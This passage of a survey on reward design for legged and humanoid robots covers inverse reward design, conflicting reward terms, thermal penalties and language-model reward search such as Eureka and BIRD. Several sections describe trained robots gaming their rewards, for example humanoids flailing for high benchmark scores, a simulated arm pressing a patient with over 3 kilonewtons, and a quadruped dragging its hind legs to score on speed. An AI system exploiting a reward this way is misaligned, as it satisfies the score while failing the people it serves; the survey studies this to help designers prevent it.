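Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps also had 5 percent lava. They measured how often the robot's route touched the lava.

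The two simpler experiments gave the robot a direct indicator of the terrain. In one, the designer had not considered lava, and the robot with inverse reward design avoided it. In the other, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but on the test maps one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that takes the reward literally may head for lava squares if they are close. The robot with inverse reward design went to them less often, because nothing in training showed which sensor to trust and its cautious planner preferred a target that both sensors recognised.

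Two harder experiments removed the indicators. Each square produced 50 numbers that varied with the terrain, and the designer forgot that lava might exist. In one, a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of known terrain converted the numbers directly into a reward. The robot with inverse reward design avoided the lava about as well as in the simpler experiments. In the other, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on these labels. All the robots did much worse, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

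The results are encouraging, but planning a route around a grid is much easier than planning how to walk on two legs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that having to solve planning problems explicitly is a bottleneck for more complex environments.

### A separate reward for each environment

A robot usually has to work in several places, and a change that corrects its behaviour in one can spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. They call this *independent reward design*. For N environments, the program combines the rewards by multiplying the evidence from each:

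P(w | all N rewards) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) · … · P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N)

The written rewards don't have to agree, because each only has to produce the right behaviour in its own environment. For example, a room with a vase and no people provides evidence about how far an arm should stay from vases, but doesn't determine the weights for people, which a room with a person can supply. The robot then plans with the average of the posterior, not the worst case.

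Ratner and colleagues compared this with the usual method of writing one reward for all the environments. Thirty people designed rewards for five grid maps, and sixty did so for a simulated seven-joint arm that moved near a table, a vase and a person. Everyone tried both methods, using sliders to set the weights. Writing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6 percent higher for ease of use. It also reduced the robot's *regret*, the true reward it lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 69.8 percent in environments participants had not designed for.

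Applying the same inference to the single rewards improved them too, but the separate rewards still did better, so treating rewards as evidence explains only part of the improvement.

The improvements were smaller in further studies on grid maps, averaging 25.7 percent less time and 43.6 percent less regret. The method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types per map, the choice was easy with or without the method, and with all five, the designer had to balance all of them at once even when working on a single map. The reduction in time was significant with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

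These studies made the designer's job easier than usual. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, so the participants only had to find weights that produced it. They didn't have to decide how close to a person's head an arm should pass, and they didn't choose the environments. If a designer chooses five environments and none contains lava, the combined reward will be no more informative about lava than Alice's was.

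### Features that nobody thought of

Inverse reward design helps only if the robot's features distinguish what the designer overlooked from familiar things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives terrain as red, green and blue values. Suppose lava is pure red, grass is pure green, and the target is yellow, which on a screen is red plus green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the three colours, the target must be worth as much as lava and grass together. So if the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava is worth 1.2. Any weights that reward the target and penalise grass will make lava the best terrain on the map. The robot is therefore certain that lava is best, and even the most cautious planner will send it there.

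The robot with 50 numbers per square did better because lava differed from the familiar terrain in ways that the training maps didn't cover. So the designer doesn't have to think of lava, but the robot needs some measurement that is different for lava than for other terrain. The 96 numbers that the Unitree G1 reads don't distinguish a hot floor from a cold one before the robot steps on it, so no inference about its reward could keep it off lava.

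Adding sensors can cause the opposite problem, because a robot with many joints and sensors is nearly always in a situation that is new in some way. If it assumes the worst about everything new, it may hardly move. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, perhaps by choosing the features or the prior.

The robot also needs to know where the designer expected it to work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a model in which, for a given true reward, the written reward doesn't depend on the robot's environment. If designers work that way, knowing the environment doesn't help the robot interpret what they wrote. Inverse reward design needs designers who fit their rewards to particular environments, and a record of those environments.

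*GIFT* (2026) tries to adapt a reward to new settings without having people teach the robot again. It does this by inferring the high-level intent behind people's demonstrations. This could let a robot use an unfamiliar object instead of avoiding it, but the robot then depends on guessing correctly what people wanted.

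## Finding where the reward conflicts with itself or with the robot

A reward can fail even if the designer is right about the world, because two of its terms conflict with each other, because it conflicts with the robot's internal state, such as the heat in its motors, or because a teacher's feedback conflicts with what the robot is currently learning.

### When standing still scores best

Suppose a humanoid's reward has only two terms, one for walking at the commanded 1 metre per second and one against effort:

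reward = exp(−error² / 0.25) − weight × effort

Effort is 1 when the robot walks at 0.9 metres per second and 0.1 when it stands still. The speed term gives 0.96 for walking and 0.02 for standing. The reward per step then depends on the effort weight:

| Effort weight | Walking | Standing still | After a fall that ends the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0 |
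| 1.1 | −0.14 | −0.09 | 0 |

Walking earns more reward than standing at a weight of 1.0. The two earn the same at about 1.05, and at 1.1 standing earns more, so the robot stands still.

If attempts end when the robot falls, however, it will fall early rather than walk or stand, because walking and standing both score below zero at these two weights. With a weight of 1.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, standing still forever gives a return of about −9. A robot that loses the same amount per step but falls after half a second gets about −2. A penalty of more than about 9 for falling would prevent the early fall, but the robot would then stand still.

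In both cases the problem is visible in the separate terms, while the total return rises during training as if the robot were making progress. If the robot is learning to stand still, the effort penalty shrinks while the speed term stays near 0.02. If it is learning to fall, the attempts get shorter.

A weight of 0.5 makes walking clearly the best behaviour, but the robot may never find it. An untrained robot that moves its legs with full effort and advances at only 0.1 metres per second scores −0.46, much worse than standing. Standing still is then a *local optimum*, meaning every small change lowers the score although a large one would raise it. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes this problem in robots that had to walk in a straight line but could satisfy the terms for smooth actions and for not turning by standing still. The designers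 therefore weighted the turning term at 0.2 for the first 200,000 steps and 0.4 after that.

A bell-shaped reward for matching the commanded speed adds to the difficulty because it is nearly flat when the robot's speed is far from the command. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot trained with this term alone kept moving hesitantly and never crossed the terrain. Adding a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the command fixed the problem.

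### Clipping and phasing in penalties

*Shape Your Body* combines clipping, which sets negative totals to zero, with penalties that grow during training:

reward = max(task terms + c × (0.05 − penalties), 0) + c × 0.05

The number c rises from 0 to 1 as the robot improves. The second 0.05 is the reward for staying upright, which no penalty can cancel.

Clipping removes the incentive to fall. But in the example with a weight of 1.1, walking and standing would both score 0 before the bonus for staying upright, so the reward would not favour walking over standing. Once the total is below zero, further penalties have no effect, so the robot could push a joint against its limit without lowering its reward. Clipping therefore works only if the intended behaviour has a positive total.

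Phasing in the penalties helps the robot find that behaviour. With the penalty at half of its 1.1 weight, walking scores 0.41 and standing −0.04, so the robot has a strong incentive to learn to walk. But walking's score turns negative when the penalty reaches 87 percent of its final weight, and standing scores higher than walking from 95 percent. Phasing in can get a robot past a local optimum, but it can't make walking the best behaviour if the final weights favour standing. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) also raises all its penalties linearly from zero over the course of training.

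### Adjusting the weight or setting limits

A program can also adjust the weights continually, as *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) does to keep a simulated four-legged robot within set limits. With only the main reward, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees and had an estimated 0.85 probability of violating its limits. The adjusted weights rose and fell with each gait cycle, which suggests that the best trade-off changes within a stride.

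*Effort weight adaptation* applies this idea to the conflict between effort and speed. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Milosevic, Franz and colleagues compared it with a method that uses limits instead of penalties. They trained three simulated human bodies to walk, the largest with 90 muscles. The reward was 1 minus effort, and the limits covered walking speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force on the ground.

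A violation subtracts nothing from the reward. Instead, the program multiplies the reward at that step, and every later reward, by

α = exp(−λ × total violation)

Milosevic and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million steps. At 0.2, a violation of 1 gives an α of 0.82, so the robot loses 18 percent of the reward it could still receive.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, walking takes an effort of 0.5 and standing 0.05, and standing still violates the speed limit by 1 at every step. Without the limit, walking has a return of 50 and standing has a return of 95. Adding the limit leaves the return for walking at 50 but reduces the return for standing to about 4. Falling early doesn't help, because no reward is negative, so a fall only loses future rewards.

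With effort weight adaptation, the training curves oscillated as the weights changed, and many of the low-effort policies couldn't stay up long enough. The method with limits reached stable walking within 5 to 10 million steps on all three bodies. Milosevic and colleagues also measured how much of each gait cycle fell within the normal human range, which neither method was designed to maximise. On the largest body, the best results were similar, but the method with limits reached its best of 62.9 percent after 21 million steps, while weight adaptation took 90 million to reach 64.6 percent. The best point in only three runs is a noisy measure of speed, though the smoother curves on all three bodies also support the conclusion that the method with limits learns faster.

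A designer still has to set the limits, which Milosevic and colleagues calibrated for each body before training. The method also discourages violations without guaranteeing that none will happen. A robot that must never exceed a limit needs a separate mechanism that blocks any action that would exceed it.

### Separating the terms during training

Another approach keeps the reward the same and changes how the learning program uses it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, trained a humanoid with a camera to cross stairs, gaps and platforms. They divided the reward into three groups, with 20 terms for locomotion, one for safe footholds and one for human-like style, and gave each group its own critic. The program combines the three critics' evaluations with weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.2.

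The physical robot walked a 1.3-kilometre outdoor route in 40 minutes without a misstep. None of the experiments replaced the three critics with one, so they don't show how much the separate critics contributed. They do show that terms can help each other, since the robot used 317 watts to cross gaps without the style reward and 214 watts with it. Speed and torque, the two terms that conflict in the standing-still example, are both in the locomotion group, so these critics would not separate them.

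In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) tested separate value estimates on their own, one for each reward term. Scores rose by 2.1 percent on 13 standard tasks but fell by an average of 12 percent on two harder ones, in which a humanoid had to run or throw while meeting extra goals such as a certain hip height.

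Munn and colleagues got better results by also changing how the terms affect the policy. Each term has a *gradient*, the direction in which changing the policy network would most improve that term. Two terms conflict if their gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. A simulated quadcopter had 0.15 conflicting pairs on average, and a two-legged robot that had to walk and use its arms had about 31. If a penalty conflicts with a task term, the program removes the part of the penalty's gradient that opposes the task:

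g_penalty ← g_penalty − (g_penalty · g_task / |g_task|²) × g_task

For example, let the task gradient be (1, 0) and the penalty gradient (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress on the task. The correction changes the penalty gradient to (0, 1), and the sum becomes (1, 1), which improves the task and, to first order, leaves the penalty unchanged.

This raised scores by 9.5 percent on average over all 15 tasks, and by 79.7 percent on the humanoid running task. The improvement tended to be larger where there was more conflict. Giving task terms priority was essential on the harder tasks, where scores fell by 17 percent when the program treated all terms equally. The correction made training up to 54 percent slower, and one four-legged robot did slightly worse.

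The method also overrides part of the written reward, since an effort penalty can no longer make the robot slow down, however large its weight. That fixes the standing-still example, but overriding the penalty would be a mistake if it protected something more important than speed. The designer now has to decide which terms are tasks and which are penalties.

### Letting the user choose the trade-off

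Some conflicts have no single right answer. A humanoid should usually keep walking as commanded, but when someone takes it by the hand, following may be better. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, trained one policy to do both. One reward term scores how well the robot matches the commanded velocity, and another scores how well it matches a velocity proportional to the force on its body. The two terms' weights always add up to 2. During training, the program draws new weights for each attempt and gives them to the policy as an input, so a user can later change the trade-off while the robot walks.

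With all the reward weight on following the force, the new policy let a person move the physical Booster T1 by pulling with about 10 newtons, compared with more than 25 for an ordinary walking policy. In simulation, the robot withstood pushes of 40 newtons in 45 percent of trials with the ordinary policy and in 85 to 100 percent with the new one, depending on the weights. At 50 newtons, it always fell with the ordinary policy but stayed up in 35 to 50 percent of trials with the new one.

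The ordinary policy had no reward for following a force, so these tests don't show that variable weights are better than a fixed compromise. Leng and colleagues compared the two only during training, where the policy with fixed, equal weights learned less steadily. With variable weights, the user also has to choose the setting and may not know which one is safe.

### Heat, charge and wear

Wörgötter's point that an observer can't see an animal's hunger or tiredness applies to robots too. Engineers can put sensors in a robot, but they write its reward before it starts work, and its condition changes as it works. Two robots can walk identically and receive the same reward while one has cold motors and the other is about to shut down. The Unitree G1's policy takes 96 numbers as input, but none of them measures temperature or charge, so it can't treat the two cases differently.

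*From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) studied overheating on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. Carrying 5 kilograms, the robot walked for 19 minutes under an ordinary learned policy before a motor reached that limit. Training curves don't show this failure, because simulated attempts last seconds and the motors take many minutes to heat up. An effort penalty doesn't reliably prevent it either, because the penalty adds up the effort of all the joints, while a single hot motor is enough to stop the robot.

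Designers can give the policy the motor temperatures and add a reward for keeping them low. In *Olaf* (2025), the neck motor of a robot built as an animated character reached 100 °C within 40 seconds without such a reward. With the reward, the motor heated much more slowly, but the robot followed its intended movements slightly less closely when the motor was near its limit.

In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a temperature reward that penalised the robot when a motor heated too fast near a limit of 60 °C. At 58 °C, a motor could warm by up to 0.7 °C per second without penalty, and at 60 °C any warming was penalised. With this reward, a Unitree A1 carrying 3 kilograms walked for more than 26 minutes, until its battery was empty. Without it, a knee motor overheated after 7 minutes. The motors started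 at different temperatures in the two tests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Such rewards are hard to learn from. According to Ségas and colleagues, 10 watts of extra heat would eventually make a motor about 20 degrees hotter, but warm it by only half a degree in 20 seconds, the length of a training attempt for Qian and colleagues. The reward therefore depends heavily on the motor's temperature at the start of the attempt. Qian and colleagues also found that their robot tended to walk cautiously even with cool motors. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) addresses this with a second policy that corrects the first policy's actions as the motors heat up, but this adds a training stage.

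Ségas and colleagues instead penalised the temperature that each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking in the same way. They calculated it from the last second or so of torques and joint speeds, so the penalty responds to a change of gait almost at once. They rescaled the temperatures so that 40 °C is 0 and 80 °C is 1, and combined the 12 motors in this way:

penalty = ((x₁²⁰ + … + x₁₂²⁰) / 12)^(1/20)

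If one motor is heading for 80 °C and the others for 40 °C, the penalty is 0.88. If all of them are heading for 60 °C, it is 0.5. With an ordinary average, the penalties would be 0.08 and 0.5, so the gait that overheats one motor would score better.

With this penalty and the same 5-kilogram load, the robot walked for 174 minutes, until its battery was empty. Its hottest motor was 14 degrees below the limit, even though the room was 4 degrees warmer than in the 19-minute test. In simulation, the hottest motor was on course to reach 72 °C, compared with 80 °C under the largest torque penalty that still let robots learn to walk on all terrains. The drawback was an 18 to 19 percent larger speed error on stairs, a difference of only 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second.

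The designer's knowledge is now in a model of how heat flows through the robot, whose 22 parameters Ségas and colleagues fitted to more than eight hours of measurements. The model predicts lower temperatures at higher speeds because moving air cools the motors, so they used the commanded speed instead of the actual one to guard against reward hacking. The policy doesn't receive the current temperatures, so it can't walk more gently when a motor is already hot.

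Robots lack sensors for some internal conditions, such as how much strength a worn joint has left. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) uses the robot's recent actions and their results to estimate how much of its original strength each joint retains. The policy can then shift work to healthier joints. It did better than policies without the estimate, but the wear was simulated.

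*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) discusses basing the reward on a robot's internal conditions. A designer could, for example, reward a robot for reducing the squared distance from a full battery. Charging from 20 to 30 percent would earn 80² − 70² = 1,500, and charging from 90 to 100 percent only 100. Unlike a fixed reward for reaching the charger, this reward depends on what the robot needs now. But someone still has to decide how much charge is worth a metre of walking, and which of several needs comes first. Discounting future rewards also makes a battery that will be flat in an hour irrelevant to the robot's next step.

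### Feedback that doesn't fit the stage of learning

A teacher's standards usually change as the robot improves. Suppose a person gives a humanoid 1 point whenever it lifts its foot properly, and stops once it does so reliably. By then the critic has learned to predict the point. Leaving later rewards aside, the reward minus the critic's prediction is now 0 − 1 = −1, so training makes lifting the foot less likely, although the teacher is satisfied. The robot starts to shuffle again and the teacher resumes giving points. The training curves would show the skill improving and declining in cycles.

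Automatic feedback can cause a similar conflict. In *GeCCo* (2025), a legged robot has to put its feet on given points and is penalized for wrong contacts. When the program sets a new target, a foot still on the old one counts as a wrong contact before the robot has had time to move it. The designers therefore reduce the penalty while the foot is still on its old target.

*GeCCo* also matches the penalties to the robot's ability. They start at zero and grow with the difficulty level, which rises when the robot completes at least ten stages in an attempt and falls when it completes fewer than five. Ségas and colleagues used a simpler schedule and switched on the heat penalty only after 5,000 rounds of training, when the robot could already cross the terrain. These schedules depend on the designer guessing when the robot is ready. A penalty that comes too early can stop the robot from learning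 the skill, and if it comes too late, the robot has to unlearn habits.

A human teacher can judge this better if the robot shows what it needs. In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024), a robot called Reachy has simulated thirst, hunger and curiosity. It makes a two-syllable sound for its most urgent need, and a person learns by trial and error which of three objects to offer. A robot could use similar sounds to signal which movement it is practising, but the teacher would have to learn them first.

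## Letting a program search for the reward function

Tuning a reward by hand is a search in which every step requires a training run. A program can do this search instead, but to tell good robots from bad ones, it needs a separate measure of what the designer wants. The total reward is not enough because, if the weights are wrong, a robot can earn the highest possible total by standing still.

### Reward and fitness

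*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) calls this measure *fitness*. The robot learns from the reward, and the designer judges the trained robot by its fitness. For a robot learning to pick up a cup, the reward might add up scores for how near the hand is to the cup, whether the fingers touch it, and how high it is. The fitness could be the share of attempts in which the robot picks up the cup.

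The *reward design problem* is to find the reward function that leads to the highest expected fitness:

R* = argmax over R of E[F(A(R))]

R is a candidate reward function. A is the procedure that trains a policy with R in a given environment, and F is the fitness of the trained policy. E is the average over everything that varies by chance, such as the starting position.

One might expect the best reward to be the fitness itself. Singh and colleagues tested this on an earlier version of Booth and colleagues' grid with food and water, where a thirsty learner can't eat. Fitness rises by 1 at every step at which the learner isn't hungry, and water adds nothing to it. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and each learner lived for 75,000 steps. The best function was:

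| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry learner therefore loses an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty, although thirst doesn't count towards fitness. The most obvious reward, a positive number for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. All the functions that beat the best reward that ignored thirst penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some rewards made the learner drink so much that it didn't eat often enough.

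In another experiment, food appeared in boxes, but only in the second half of the learner's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry learner −0.01 while a box was half open and usually −0.05 otherwise. The learner therefore practised opening boxes before they contained any food, and could eat as soon as food appeared.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute such differences to the learner's limits. They simulated a bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors and notices a worm only when it is on the same square. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate less than one worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60. With the best reward they found, it ate 745. That reward gave much more weight to trying actions the bird hadn't taken recently than to eating. A bird that could remember where it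 had looked ate 1,153.

In a version where the bird could see the worm but plan only a few steps ahead, a different reward again helped. The advantage disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm.

A reward can therefore be the best one for a limited robot even if a perfect learner would behave differently under it. Ng and colleagues had a different aim, since their potentials leave the best policy unchanged. R* is also specific to one learning procedure, so changing the algorithm can make another reward better, as it did with Booth and colleagues' hand-written functions.

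### A language model writes the candidates

Learning on a small grid takes so little computation that a program can try thousands of reward functions. For a humanoid, each candidate can require a full training run, so the program has to choose its candidates well. Some early programs evolved reward formulas, which took many evaluations, and others tuned the weights of terms that people had already chosen.

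Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4, a language model, to write the candidates. Their program, also called Eureka, works in a loop:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that names the quantities a reward can use. It writes 16 reward functions as Python code.
2. The program discards functions that don't run.
3. It trains a policy with each of the others.
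4. It measures the fitness of each policy.
5. It selects the reward whose policy has the highest fitness.
6. It gives the language model this reward, along with a record of how each term and the fitness changed during training, and asks for 16 revised versions.

A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs per task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives an example of one round with eight candidate functions for a simulated arm pressing a button. All eight ran without errors. The best led to a policy that succeeded in 89 percent of attempts, and the worst to one that never succeeded. The program kept the best function, and the language model revised it using the record of reward terms, such as those for reaching and pressing.

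Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Its rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' designers on 24 of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent. The result is more impressive because the learning settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards. However, Eureka had many attempts at each task and selected its rewards by the same measure that the comparison used.

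When Ma and colleagues withheld the record of individual terms and gave the language model only the fitness, the average score fell by 28.6 percent on the nine tasks where they tested this. The fitness alone doesn't show which term needs changing.

Eureka also trained a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen for many turns in a row. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations and then continued training on the spinning sequence. A hand that started with the sequence couldn't complete a single turn.

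On several two-handed tasks, Eureka did better when it started from a human-written reward, even a poor one, than when it started from nothing. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. If so, a search helps designers by combining the quantities for them.

### When the fitness leaves something out

Ma and colleagues also recognised that a fitness measure may not match what people want. They had a person replace the automatic record with written comments while the program trained a humanoid to run. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred this humanoid to the one from the ordinary search. The preferred humanoid ran a bit slower, but its gait was safer and more stable.

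*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that has to walk behind a package and push it gently to a target. The rewards from people and from Eureka led it to kick or throw the package, and the benchmark's success measure checks only that the package arrives. The paper's program, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks and has a vision-language model score videos of each one. On four humanoid tasks, RDA succeeded about as often as Eureka and got higher ratings for following the instructions, although those ratings came from another vision-language model.

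Other successors change how the program chooses candidates. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives language models three roles: looking for new kinds of reward, making cautious refinements, and recombining the best rewards so far. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tries to predict, without extensive training runs, which reward terms affect the task. An unguided language model may reward something irrelevant, such as the speed at which a robot lifts a pot.

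### Fourteen methods on one benchmark

These methods are hard to compare because their inventors used different language models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, deals with this by putting 14 published methods into one program, called BIRD. The researchers compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks, with the language model Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search, while the sixth, CARD, trained four.

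REvolve performed best overall. It keeps several groups of reward functions and creates new ones from the best in each group. It came first on three of the four sets of tasks and second to RDA on the humanoid tasks. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest. CARD trailed by less than one would expect, given that it used about a tenth of the training.

Later rounds of a search helped less and less. The researchers think this is because most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and the language model mainly adjusts the weights. When Eureka was limited to 16 candidates, revising them over several rounds instead of writing them all at once made little difference on seven of ten tasks, but it helped on the other three, which were harder.

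The searches also didn't rediscover the rewards that came with the benchmarks. The researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own, using a distance that ignores differences due only to potentials. On the arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. Closeness to the benchmark's reward was almost unrelated to how well the trained robots scored. This fits Singh and colleagues' argument that the best reward to learn from need not resemble the measure of success.

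The researchers then tested 30 design choices by adding each one to up to three of the methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- using task success as the fitness
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

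Many of the researchers' own ideas made no clear difference. One safeguard checked whether a reward scored an expert's behaviour above random movements, and it rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Language models apparently write rewards that pass such a simple check, so the check can't separate good rewards from mediocre ones.

The researchers next built two new methods out of simple choices. They started from RDA and tried 24 combinations on four arm tasks. The result, ERA-U, adds five things to RDA:

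- The language model explains its idea before writing the code.
- The program keeps the policy version that scored highest on its own reward.
- The vision-language model rates each policy twice on a continuous scale.
- It also sees the robot's measured state, in addition to the video.
- A new reward replaces the old one only if it does better.

ERA-S differs from ERA-U only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's own reward instead of the vision-language model's rating. The two methods took the first two places in the overall ranking, and kept them when the researchers excluded the tasks they had used to develop ERA-U. Searching over reward-design methods can therefore work better than relying on intuition, at least with the language models tested.

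### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the researchers also watched 257 video clips of trained robots and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. The clips didn't identify the method used. The table gives the rank correlation between these ratings and the benchmark scores.

| Tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Robot arm handling objects (Meta-World) | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies (MuJoCo) | 0.57 |
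| Robot arm caring for a patient (Assistax) | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 0.26 |

Part of the disagreement on the last two sets of tasks comes from the raters, because people can see whether a drawer is open more easily than how hard an arm is pressing or how fast an awkward humanoid is moving. Flaws in the benchmarks also contributed. Of 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's target reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly.

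The benchmark's reward was itself easy to exploit. To test whether the odd policies came from the reward or from reinforcement learning, the researchers programmed two silly behaviours by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

In one of the patient-care tasks, a robot arm had to scratch an itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward, which included terms for contact force, even though at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on a separate measure based on human preferences.

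Two raters who helped to design the study are a small and unrepresentative sample. But the measured force and the hand-programmed behaviours don't depend on the raters' opinions, and they are strong evidence that a robot can behave badly and still get a high score.

### Learning from failed rewards

Eureka revises only the best reward from the previous round, so it can lose a useful idea from a reward that failed for another reason. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) keeps every experiment in a tree. Each entry contains the reward, the trained policy, the intended change, the training statistics and a video model's description of what the robot did. One language model proposes which earlier reward to revisit and what to change, another criticises the proposal, and a third decides.

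This is useful for movements that are easier to recognise than to put into a formula. A four-legged robot trained to trot may pull itself forward with its front legs and drag its hind legs, which earns a high reward for speed. ROOT can return to an earlier reward function that produced better leg movements and change only its speed term.

Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven tasks with four simulated robots. A panel of three other video models rated its behaviour 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 for the strongest earlier method. On trotting, ROOT scored 86.8 percent on a measure that combines staying up, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, compared with 79.6 percent for Eureka. Another method scored much higher on making a robot creep like a spider (54 percent against ROOT's 36). People modestly preferred ROOT's behaviour, choosing it in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons,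 depending on the task.

The history seems to be the most important part. Removing it cut average accuracy on three difficult tasks from 51 to 11 percent, and removing the video descriptions as well cut it to 2 percent. The reported variation comes from repeated tests of each selected policy, not from repeated searches, so luck in the search may explain some of the difference.

The trotting policy also worked on a physical Unitree Go2, where its rhythm was more regular than that of the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained with a hand-written reward. Such physical measurements matter because video ratings can be badly wrong. The panel rated another method's trot 3.94 out of 5, although that trot scored 0 percent on the combined measure.

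### Trying a reward without training a policy

Training a policy for every candidate reward function uses the most computation in these searches. Xu, Bian and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *InterEvolve* by training one humanoid controller in advance on recordings of people handling objects. The controller can then respond to a new reward without further training.

It does this with a bank of about 50,000 stored situations sₙ. During its training, the model learned a list of numbers B(sₙ) for each one, which describes how different behaviours lead there. The program scores all the stored situations with the new reward r and computes a weighted sum:

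z ∝ Σ αₙ B(sₙ), where αₙ ∝ r(sₙ) · exp(β · r(sₙ))

The result z determines which behaviour the controller produces, and β sets how much extra weight the sum gives to situations with a high reward. In a test on kicking a box, the robot never succeeded with β at 0, because the few relevant situations had almost no effect on the average. It succeeded in 59 percent of attempts with β at 10 and in 28 percent with β at 30, when only three situations carried nearly all the weight.

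The rewards are short programs with stages. In a reward for putting a box on a table, for example, the first stage rewards holding the box high and moving it towards the target. Once the box is within about 20 centimetres of the target, the second stage rewards letting go and keeping still. A language model changes the stages and terms, and a numerical optimiser tunes the constants, because language models are better at choosing a structure than at finding exact numbers.

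Xu and colleagues tested the method on eight kinds of task, such as carrying a box, tipping it over and pushing it around an obstacle. The average success rates were:

| Reward program | Success |
|---|---|
| Written by a person, constants tuned | 18.0% |
| Language model's first version, constants tuned | 34.6% |
| After the full search | 86.5% |

The full search used 2.1 hours on a graphics processor per kind of task, compared with 0.6 for tuning alone, so it also had more chances to find a good program. But tuning couldn't fix a bad structure. Even after tuning, neither the person's program nor the language model's first version ever got the robot to carry the box at chest height, while the final program always did. When the language model was limited to a single stage, average success fell to 44.7 percent.

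The search sometimes found a new way to use the controller's skills. The recordings didn't include rotating a box in place, but when given that task, the robot held the box with both hands and walked around it. The robot can't learn entirely new movements this way, though, because the controller never changes. Xu and colleagues also used a physical Unitree G1 to run programs for kicking and pushing a box.

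### What is left for the designer

These programs automate much of reward writing, including the choice of terms, their shapes and their weights. The designer still describes the task, provides the simulator and decides how to measure success. A mistaken assumption in any of these can lead to the wrong behaviour even if none of the reward terms is bad.

Task descriptions usually specify what the robot should achieve but omit much of how it should do it. A description of scratching an itch may leave out how hard to press, because a person would never press too hard. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also reports inaccurate task descriptions and camera views that hid whether the robot had succeeded. A language model can fill some gaps from general knowledge, but the designer then relies on its guesses.

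A program search judges rewards by how well they work in simulation, so it can fit them to the simulated objects, much as a designer can fit a reward to a flat floor. Xu and colleagues searched for reward programs using one large box, and the search fitted the programs to that box. When they ran the programs unchanged on three other boxes that the controller already knew, average success dropped from 86.5 percent to between 36 and 59 percent. The program for pushing a box to a mark fell from 100 percent to zero on all three. After people adapted the programs to the new boxes, the averages rose to between 79 and 89 percent.

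DrEureka, a later version of Eureka, reduces this dependence by varying the simulated physics during training and comparing the resulting policies on a physical robot. Simulations may also need to be longer so that the fitness reflects problems that develop slowly, such as overheating motors.

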